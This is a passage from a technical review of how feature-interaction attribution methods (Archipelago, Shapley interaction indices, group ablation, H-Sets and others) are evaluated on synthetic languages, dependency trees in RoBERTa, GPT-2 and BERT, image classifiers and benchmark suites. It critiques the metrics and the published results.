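Jumelet and Zuidema compared seven methods: Archipelago, the two Shapley-based indices, Integrated Hessians, the Hessian, a version of the Hessian multiplied by the inputs, and group ablation. The Hessian here means the squared second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs. Group ablation measures how much the output falls when two features are removed together.

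These are the ARR values for the Identity Rule. The last two columns average the results over many baseline strings:

| Method | No baseline | Zeros | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | – | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | – | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | – | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | – | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
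| Hessian | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Hessian × input | 0.66 | – | – | – |

For Dyck-2, one baseline replaces every bracket with the same bracket of the other type, so ([]) becomes [()]. Others draw the missing brackets from the data, using marginal or conditional removal:

| Method | Zeros | Types swapped | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Marginal, three versions | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
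| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.821–0.938 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | 0.554 | – | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.895 | 0.876–0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.881–0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 | – | – |

The two Hessian methods, which need no baseline, scored 0.413 and 0.542.

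For the Shapley-based methods, the choice of baseline mattered much more than the choice of index. On Dyck-2, they were barely better than chance with zeros and perfect or nearly so with swapped types. One likely reason is that the network's perfect accuracy covers only well-formed strings and strings with one error, and nothing in training determined how it should respond to a string half full of zeros. Swapping types keeps the input a sequence of brackets, but this baseline was designed for Dyck-2 and has no obvious equivalent in English. Conditional removal did almost as well without a specially designed baseline. To apply it, however, Jumelet and Zuidema generated every string of the language up to a certain length, which is impossible for English.

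The palindrome results were similar. Group ablation and both Shapley-based indices scored 0.999 or 1.000 when they averaged over well-formed baseline strings, while Archipelago scored between 0.356 and 0.717.

### Why Archipelago did poorly without shared parents

In all three languages, each relevant symbol has just one partner, so shared parents in the grammar can't explain Archipelago's low scores. Its scoring rule is one likely cause. Suppose the Identity Rule input is "aabcb", the baseline is the well-formed string "ccabc", and a perfect classifier outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others. Archipelago correctly puts the first two symbols in one set, but replacing the baseline's first two symbols with "aa" leaves the output at 1, so the set scores zero. With a corrupted baseline, the same replacement raises the output from 0 to 1. This fits the published ARR values of 0.24 for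 the well-formed baseline and 1.00 for the corrupted one.

Dyck-2 adds a problem with merging, because a perfect classifier has a joint interaction among all the brackets even though the grammar has separate pairs. A string is well-formed only if all its bracket pairs match. For strings in which only the bracket types can differ, the classifier therefore computes a product with one factor per pair, which is 1 if the types match and 0 if they don't. If one pair is broken, breaking another doesn't change the output, so brackets from different pairs interact too.

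The string ([]) with the swapped baseline [()] shows what each score makes of this:

| Score for a perfect classifier | Two matching brackets | Any other two brackets | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect strength, before merging | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ArchAttribute, each pair scored separately | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| ArchAttribute, after merging | 0 | 0 | 0.5 if ties share a rank |
| Shapley interaction index or Shapley-Taylor | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
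| Group ablation, as defined above | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ArchDetect, which tests each pair for an interaction, gives the matching brackets the highest strength. It also finds a non-zero strength for every other pair, so merging all detected pairs puts the whole string in one set. Archipelago's published ARR with this baseline, 0.528, is close to what a tie would give. But its ARR with well-formed baseline strings, 0.250, is well below chance, so ties can't be the whole explanation. Jumelet and Zuidema don't say in the paper what score they used for two symbols in different sets.

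The test didn't need the merging step, because one can rank ArchDetect's strengths directly. In the three-feature example, they are 4 for p with a, 9 for p with b and 0 for a with b, which also gives an ARR of 1. Because the strengths are squared, the ranking would also include negative interactions. It would test only the detection half of Archipelago, but that half is the one meant to find related features.

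### What group ablation ranks

In the three-feature example, removing p with either child lowers the output from 6 to 0, and removing a and b lowers it from 6 to 1:

| Pair | Output after removal | Group ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| p, a | 0 | 6 |
| p, b | 0 | 6 |
| a, b | 1 | 5 |

Both children rank p first, by 6 to 5, so the ARR is 1. Unlike the interaction scores, however, group ablation also includes each feature's separate effect. If rᵢ is the fall in output when only feature i is removed, and Iᵢⱼ is the joint effect of i and j when everything else is present, then

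$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i,j\})=r_i+r_j-I_{ij}$$

Within feature i's row, rᵢ is the same for every partner j, so the order depends on rⱼ − Iᵢⱼ. A strong positive interaction therefore moves a partner down the ranking. Partner p still ranks first for feature a because removing p alone causes a drop of 6, which leaves 4 after subtracting their interaction of 2. Removing b alone causes a drop of 3, and b has no interaction with a, so its value stays at 3.

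A high ARR can thus come from a parent that has a large effect on its own. The additive function 3.5p + a + 1.5b has no interactions, but its group ablation scores are 4.5, 5 and 2.5, and both children again rank p first. The reverse error is also possible. Adding 5b to the three-feature example leaves every interaction unchanged but changes the scores to 6, 11 and 10, so a now ranks b above p and the ARR drops to 0.5.

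Group ablation has a published ARR of 1.000 on Dyck-2, but as defined it should rank the true partner last, because replacing both brackets of a matching pair with the other type leaves the string well-formed, as the earlier table shows. The published result requires the opposite sign or the opposite ranking order. With the sign reversed, the three-feature example gives −6, −6 and −5, and that example's ARR changes from 1 to 0.

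### RoBERTa and dependency trees

For the English test, Jumelet and Zuidema used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, trained further on CoLA. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as linguistically acceptable or not. For each word, the researchers compared its interactions with the dependency tree produced by spaCy, an automatic parser, and measured how highly the word's parent ranked among those interactions. They left the root word out of the average because it has no parent.

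They kept only sentences of at most 14 words, so that they could compute the Shapley-based scores exactly, and removed any sentence containing a word that RoBERTa splits into several pieces. About 60% of the original validation set remained.

Archipelago was excluded because several children might interact with the same parent, while the method puts each word in only one set. The structure of a dependency tree makes the problem easy to see:

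```
              mixed
            /   |   \
           I  sugar  into
                |      |
               the   butter
                       |
                      the
```

If Archipelago detected exactly the tree's six links, merging would put the whole sentence in one set. All pairs would then have the same score, so Archipelago's ARR would be at chance level despite perfect detection.

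Words can be merged without sharing a parent. On the right of the tree, "into", "butter" and "the" form a chain in which no word has two children, but they still end up in one set because "butter" is the child of one word and the parent of another. To avoid merging, Archipelago would have to detect only pairs with no word in common, which in this sentence means at most three of the six pairs. Jumelet and Zuidema were therefore right to exclude its merged scores, but they could still have ranked ArchDetect's pair strengths, which take at most 212 model calls for a 14-word sentence.

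The other methods gave these ARR values:

| Method | Zeros | Padding token | Words drawn separately | Words drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

Group ablation, whose sign is uncertain, gave the best result, 0.757. The Shapley interaction index came close at 0.746 and measures interactions more directly. A baseline of zeros worked poorly for the index on Dyck-2 but was its best baseline here, so results on the artificial languages did not show which baseline would work for English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the Attribution Generalisation problem. They also note that RoBERTa may use the dependency structure less than expected, in which case a low ARR would not mean that the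 method had failed.

### How much of the result is just word order?

Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that interactions and dependency structure are strongly aligned, because many ARR values are far above 0.5, the level expected by chance. But chance is a low standard for English. A word's parent is often close by, so a method that favours nearby words would score above 0.5 without using any grammar.

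The example sentence shows how large this effect can be. If each word ranks the others only by how close they are, with ties sharing their average rank, the tree above gives:

| Word | Parent | Relative rank of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| I | mixed | 1.0 |
| the (first) | sugar | 0.9 |
| sugar | mixed | 0.5 |
| into | mixed | 0.2 |
| the (second) | butter | 0.9 |
| butter | into | 0.8 |
| **Average** | | **0.72** |

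One sentence can't establish the average for the whole dataset, but 0.72 is close to the best published values, and the study doesn't control for distance. Group ablation scored 0.93 on this sentence, so its score there reflects more than closeness, but Jumelet and Zuidema chose the sentence as an example of a high score.

They also found that ARR fell as sentences got longer, with a correlation of −0.38 for group ablation with the padding token. They attribute this to the parent being less likely to have the strongest interaction when there are more words. That would explain why the parent ranks first less often, but not why ARR falls, because relative rank already adjusts for the number of candidate words, and a random ranking gets about 0.5 at any length. The fall more likely means that the scores match the tree less well in longer sentences.

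ARR correlated more weakly, at 0.14, with RoBERTa's prediction that a sentence is acceptable. Jumelet and Zuidema take this to mean that the structure they measured only partly drives the model's judgement. One serious error can make a whole sentence unacceptable, just as one can make a bracket string ill-formed, so words may interact even if they are far apart in the tree.

### Comparing interactions with distance in the tree

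Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) controlled for position in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. They computed Shapley-Taylor scores for pairs of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads, and counted the links between the two tokens in the dependency tree. If the model combines grammatically related words more strongly, scores should fall as the number of links grows.

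Every pair has its own score, so the analysis doesn't need a partition. In the three-feature example, p is one link from each child, and the children are two links apart. The scores of 2, 3 and 0 follow the expected pattern. Unlike ARR, the comparison also uses sibling pairs such as a and b, so an overlap between two children can weaken the correlation even if both interact strongly with their parent.

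The models were GPT-2, which predicts the next token from those before it, and BERT, which fills in a masked token from the words on both sides. The texts came from Wikipedia and were cut off after 20 tokens. Because the models return many numbers at once, Singhvi and colleagues computed an interaction for each number and took the length of the resulting vector, so their scores measure strength but have no sign.

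In both models, interactions became weaker as the two tokens moved further apart and as the pair moved further from the token being predicted. This supports the concern about the RoBERTa study, because a score that depends on closeness will tend to favour parents whether or not the model uses syntax. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that matched on both distances and calculated a separate correlation for each combination of distances.

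For GPT-2, all 15 significant correlations between tree distance and interaction strength were negative, ranging from −0.05 to −0.09. For BERT, five were negative and five positive, ranging from −0.09 to 0.04. The GPT-2 result is consistent but small, although Singhvi and colleagues describe it as "a strong correlation". Even a correlation of −0.09 means tree distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranked scores.

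In an earlier version of the same study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024), Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The correlations were negative for both models but stronger for BERT, which they took as evidence that BERT relies more on syntax. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, an even earlier workshop abstract, drew the same conclusion. The 2024 version used the same models and text collection but cut texts off after 50 tokens instead of 20. The syntax section of the 2025 paper doesn't discuss the reversal. Until someone explains it, neither version is good evidence about which type of model depends more on grammar.

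The results for idioms are easier to interpret. Singhvi and colleagues compared idioms such as "close call", whose meaning can't be worked out from the separate words, with common phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meaning. In both GPT-2 and BERT, words in idioms interacted more strongly than words in common phrases, which in turn interacted more strongly than the average pair of words the same distance apart. Frequent co-occurrence alone can't explain the difference between idioms and common phrases, since the words in both often appear together.

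A similar pattern appeared in Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model. Neighbouring sounds interacted more where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met. This fits what phoneticians know, because the surrounding consonants change how a vowel sounds. These tests suggest that Shapley-Taylor scores can detect meaningful structure, even though the evidence for dependency trees is weak.

### Tests on newer models

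GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 or 2019 and are far smaller than current language models. No published test seems to compare interaction scores with parse trees in a recent large model. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024), a doctoral thesis, includes the RoBERTa study as a chapter, but this is the same experiment, not a replication.

The closest newer test uses human labels instead of grammar. Kang and colleagues took questions whose answers depend on at most three sentences of a longer text and checked whether interaction methods found the sentences people marked as relevant. They compared the ten highest-ranked interactions from SPEX, their sparse search method, with those from Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, both limited to groups of three. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences at every number of model calls they tried.

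This test doesn't require interactions to be disjoint, so one sentence can be important together with several others. But it has the same weakness as a comparison with a parse tree, because the labels show which sentences a person needs to answer the question, and the model may have used different ones.

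## How do other evaluators adapt, restrict or exclude these methods?

Jumelet and Zuidema left Archipelago out of their English test because it can't represent several children with one parent. Other evaluators have kept such methods and changed the test instead. They score the pairs before merging, supply the sets themselves, fix the number of sets, or add up scores so that two explanations can be compared. These choices are often reasonable, but they change what the final scores measure.

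### Archipelago's own tests

Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago's two components separately. For ArchDetect, they wrote four functions of 40 features, with an input of all 1s and a baseline of all −1s. Two of them, F2 and F3, contain overlapping rules. Each rule contributes 1 if its 20 features all have the required values, and −1 otherwise. One rule covers features 1 to 20 and the other covers features 11 to 30, so they share ten features. F1 has many shared parents, because each of the features 11 to 20 interacts separately with each of the features 21 to 30. The two rules in F4 share no features.

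The test measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't interact. ArchDetect scored a perfect 1.0 on all four functions. However, the test ranked pairs before merging, so it didn't cover the sets that Archipelago actually scores. Suppose we instead count two features as interacting whenever they end up in the same merged set:

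| Function | Interacting pairs | Sets after merging | Other pairs inside these sets | AUC after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 145 | 1–10 and 11–30 | 90 | 0.93 |
| F2 and F3 | 335 | 1–30 | 100 | 0.89 |
| F4 | 193 | 1–3 and 11–30 | 0 | 1.00 |

The loss is small because most pairs inside these sets interact. Sentences would be a harder test, because merging pairs that match a parse tree puts all the words in one set, which lowers the AUC to 0.5.

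Integrated Hessians has no result for F2 to F4, and the other four competitors scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on them. The Shapley interaction index would have an AUC of 1.0 on F2 if it were computed exactly, because its exact scores are 4/19 for pairs that belong to both rules, 2/19 for pairs that belong to one and 0 for all others. Exact scores for 40 features require about a trillion model outputs, so the published 0.50 must come from an estimate. If features are switched on and off at random, the other 18 features in a rule are all on only about once in 262,000 draws, and in all other draws the pair seems not to interact.

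ArchDetect avoids this problem because one of its two contexts always has all other features present. This is a practical advantage, though Tsang and colleagues chose functions suited to these contexts. They also checked whether a third, random context would change which pairs ranked highest in a language model and an image classifier, and found that the ranking soon became stable. This is weaker support than it seems, because a random context rarely activates a rule with many features, so the ranking could stay the same even if ArchDetect had missed an interaction.

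ArchAttribute was tested on sets that annotators had already chosen. The phrase correlation of 0.836 mentioned earlier was measured on phrases from the dataset. The next best method, Sampling Occlusion, scored 0.794 and works only on runs of neighbouring words. The image test used labelled segments and measured whether a method gave higher scores to segments showing the object that the classifier had named. ArchAttribute's AUC was 0.919, compared with 0.786 for Integrated Gradients. These are good results for the scoring rule, but they would be the same if ArchDetect had found all the wrong sets. The merged sets appear only in pictures of individual examples.

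The methods in this comparison also didn't all do the same task, since some scored only pairs. Each method's correlation used its own highest and lowest 10% of scores, so even two methods that could score every phrase may have been judged on different phrases. Tsang and colleagues report similar results for other percentages. They ran a disjoint version of MAHE, which avoids the method's identifiability problem by not allowing sets to overlap. Its phrase correlation of 0.702 is not evidence about the version that allows overlapping sets.

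A further test on single words suggests that the published differences are not all differences between methods. It compared each word's score with the word's weight in a simple linear model:

| Method | Correlation for single words |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.754 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.168 |

For a single word, the Shapley interaction index is the ordinary Shapley value. Shapley-Taylor also gives the Shapley value if its maximum order is one, and gives the same score as ArchAttribute if the order is higher. With exact calculations and the same baseline, Shapley-Taylor would therefore tie with one of the other two methods. It does not, which suggests estimation error or a difference between the implementations.

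### Giving every method five sets

*H-Sets* compares Archipelago with H-Sets, a newer method for image classifiers. The new method starts from an important pixel and uses second derivatives to find pixels that interact with it. It adds those pixels to a set, then adds the pixels that interact with them, until the set reaches a maximum size. The maximum was 2,000 features for ImageNet photographs and 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The method then starts again in another region of the image, until it has five sets.

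The experimenters limited Archipelago to five sets as well, "for a fair comparison". Five sets from each method are not equivalent, however, because Archipelago's sets consist of whole image segments and those of H-Sets consist of individual pixels. The limit also differs from that in Archipelago's original examples, which used the five strongest *pairs*. Five pairs merge into a single set if they all share a parent and remain five sets if they have no segments in common.

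The main measure, ROAD, removes the highest-scored pixels step by step, fills the gaps from surrounding pixels and records how much the classifier's output falls. A larger fall is better. The results below average over 1,000 correctly classified images. DeepLIFT, which scores pixels separately by comparing a network's activations with those for a reference image, appears only in the paper's appendix:

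| Images and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | H-Sets | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
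| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

H-Sets beat Archipelago in all eight comparisons. This is good evidence that its maps rank pixels better, but not that its sets are better, because ROAD uses only the ranking of the pixels. Two explanations that group the pixels differently get the same result if their final maps match. ROAD also disadvantages coarse sets, because a map with one score per set gives no order for removing the features within a set.

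A method can get a high ROAD score without detecting interactions. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't detect them, yet Integrated Gradients beat Archipelago on every CUB network and DeepLIFT beat H-Sets on two ImageNet networks.

A second measure, *faithfulness correlation*, compares the scores of random groups of pixels with the change in output after replacing them. The published figures don't support the paper's claim that H-Sets was consistently best on this measure. On DenseNet, Archipelago scored 0.059 on ImageNet and 0.111 on CUB, while H-Sets scored 0.034 and 0.029. The standard deviations were above 0.1, so the measure hardly distinguishes the two methods there.

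The experimenters also compared how strongly each map concentrates its scores on a few pixels, using an index from 0 to 1. On ImageNet with MobileNet, H-Sets scored 0.95 and Archipelago 0.91. But raising the maximum set size from 2,000 to 5,000 features lowered H-Sets' score to 0.85. Increasing the number of sets from one to nine lowered it from 0.98 to 0.88, while the ROAD result stayed between 0.35 and 0.37. There is no similar check for Archipelago, so we don't know whether five sets was a good choice for it.

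H-Sets doesn't merge sets that share a pixel. Its published algorithm stops a pixel from entering the same set twice, but not from entering two different sets. Suppose p and a from the three-feature example lie in different image regions and each set may contain two features. A search from p then adds b, p's stronger partner, and a search from a adds p. This produces the overlapping sets {p,b} and {p,a}, which Archipelago would merge.

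The paper doesn't discuss this case or explain how the final map combines two scores for one pixel. Its claim that the total score never exceeds the change in the model's output is also wrong. The method scores a set by adding up gradient-based scores for randomly drawn subsets. If it draws each non-empty subset of {p,b} once, the set gets 3.5 + 1.5 + 5/√2, or about 8.5, which exceeds the whole output of 6.

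The search also misses negative interactions, because it keeps a pair only if the second derivative is above a positive threshold. In p + 8pa − 3pb, it would find the interaction between p and a but never the one between p and b.

*H-Sets* excludes Faith-Shap as impractical for images because the method has to go through too many subsets. This reason is fair for pixels, but the comparison includes methods that work on larger image segments, and sampling makes Shapley-based interaction scores practical for dozens of segments. The exclusion is based on the computation required by one way of running Faith-Shap, so it is not evidence about the method's accuracy.

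### Comparing sums instead of single effects

If a model's true effects overlap, an evaluator can also merge them for the comparison and leave the explanation unchanged. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested five methods that score single features, including SHAP and LIME. They built the test models as sums of known effects, some involving one feature and others several.

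Such a method has no score for the interaction between p and a, so one can't directly compare the explanation's effects with the model's. The MatchEffects procedure first links every effect in the model to every effect in the explanation that shares a feature with it. It then merges linked effects into groups, much as Archipelago merges overlapping pairs. Within each group, it compares the sum of the true effects with the sum of the explanation's scores.

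In the three-feature example, the true effects are 1 for p, 2 for {p,a} and 3 for {p,b}. With the same baseline, SHAP gives 3.5 to p, 1 to a and 1.5 to b. Because p belongs to all three true effects, the procedure puts everything in one group and compares the total of the true effects, 6, with the total of the SHAP values, also 6. An explanation that gave all 6 to b and nothing to p or a would also pass. When features share a parent, the comparison therefore tests only completeness within the group.

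Adding up the effects makes sense because, as with MAHE, one can divide a function between overlapping terms in several ways that all have the same sum. The procedure avoids choosing between these divisions, but it also can't test how an explanation divides credit between p, a and b.

The comparison is more informative with several groups. If we add 4c to the example, {p,a,b} should get 6 and c should get 4, so an explanation that moves credit between the groups makes an error. Carmichael and Scheirer required more than one group for their trained models. Their main error measure, cosine distance, compares the proportions between the groups' scores and ignores their overall size, so it would always be zero with one group and a positive score.

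On the three tabular datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while the errors of LIME, MAPLE and PDP (partial dependence) ranged from 0.062 to 0.962. On small images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error was 0.049 and the other methods' errors were at least 0.175. SHAP's lower error is to be expected, because different groups don't interact, so exact Shapley values with marginal removal always give each group the correct total, however they divide it among the members. SHAP's remaining error must therefore come mostly from estimation.

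The same reasoning helps explain why SHAPR did worse than SHAP, which Carmichael and Scheirer found surprising. SHAPR accounts for dependence between features, as conditional removal does, so it can move credit from one group to another when features in the two groups are correlated. The procedure counts this as an error because it tests explanations of the model's formula, not of the data.

Carmichael and Scheirer's procedure can also handle methods that score interactions, though they didn't test any. If an explanation contained exactly the effects {p}, {p,a} and {p,b}, the procedure would compare each of them separately. This would be a much stricter test than the one for SHAP, which checks only the total. A ranking of both kinds of method could therefore place the more detailed explanation lower because more of its parts could be wrong.

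### Test functions with known interactions

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of small tests in which each neural network has one known behaviour. Most of the networks for tabular data are built by hand, so their behaviour doesn't depend on training. In the interaction test, a categorical feature (0 or 1) sets the weight of a continuous feature. For example, a person's age group might determine how much salary counts towards a credit score.

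With weights of 1 and 3, the function is p + 2pa, where p is the continuous feature and a selects the weight. When both are 1, the output is 3. The Shapley value assigns 2 to p and 1 to a, but another reasonable answer assigns all 3 to p because a only changes p's weight. To compute an error, the benchmark has to treat one answer as correct.

The results show how much the choice of network matters. The table gives the average squared error for seven methods, all of which score single features. In the conflict test, one feature can cancel the effect of another, which is also an interaction:

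| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME, linear | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
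| LIME, lasso | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.113 |

The three methods at the top use a network's gradients or internal activations. They were perfect on the hand-built interaction network but lost this advantage when Lee and colleagues trained a network on the same task. On the conflict test, training instead reduced their errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that conflicting features push gradients inside the hand-built network to zero, and that a trained network spreads the conflict over more units. A result from a hand-built network therefore depends on the network's design, even when the function it computes is known exactly.

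Sampled Shapley values had similar errors on both versions of the interaction network. The method was accurate on a simple weighted sum, so its error of 0.073 probably means that it detects the interaction but divides the credit differently from the benchmark's correct answer. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values by regression, so its larger error, especially on the conflict test, is a sign of poor estimation.

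These tests don't cover shared parents. In the interaction test, as Lee and colleagues describe it, each continuous feature has one associated categorical feature. Two other tests use Boolean AND and OR, where all the features act together and a single merged set would be appropriate. The benchmark also accepts any Boolean formula, including ones with a shared parent, such as "(p and a) or (p and b)". But for general formulas it provides no correct scores and measures only how well an explanation predicts changes in the output. The main results don't include such a formula. The software can be extended, so a test based on p + 2pa + 3pb would be easy to add.

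### Reading a table with gaps

When methods score sets of different sizes, their results may differ partly because of the sizes. Suppose we judge ordinary Shapley values by adding them up within a set and comparing the sum with the set's joint effect. In the three-feature example, the average error is 1.67 for single features, 1.67 for pairs and zero for all three features together. A table that tested Shapley values only on complete inputs would therefore show no error, even though they do poorly on pairs. A fair table would first compare all methods on the sets they can all score, then report larger sets separately.

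The maximum order can also change within one column. In the SPEX tests on film reviews, Faith-Banzhaf's maximum order fell from four to two as the reviews grew longer. The drop in its accuracy reflects both the longer reviews and the lower order, so it doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

Missing results can also distort an average. In Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic tests, LIME failed to explain many of the models, and those it could explain at larger sizes were simpler. Its average therefore covered easier cases than the other methods' averages, which made LIME seem to improve as the number of features grew. Excluding the models LIME could not explain from every method's average would make the comparison fair but hide the failures, so readers also need the failure rate.

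The reason a method is missing also matters. Archipelago can't give p separate scores with a and b, however much computation is available. Faith-Shap can, so evaluators who leave it out to save computation could instead try it with fewer features or use a sampling method. In either case, "best" means best among the methods in the table. Even if every method has a result, the table can't show whether a method handles a shared parent unless some feature in the test has more than one partner.
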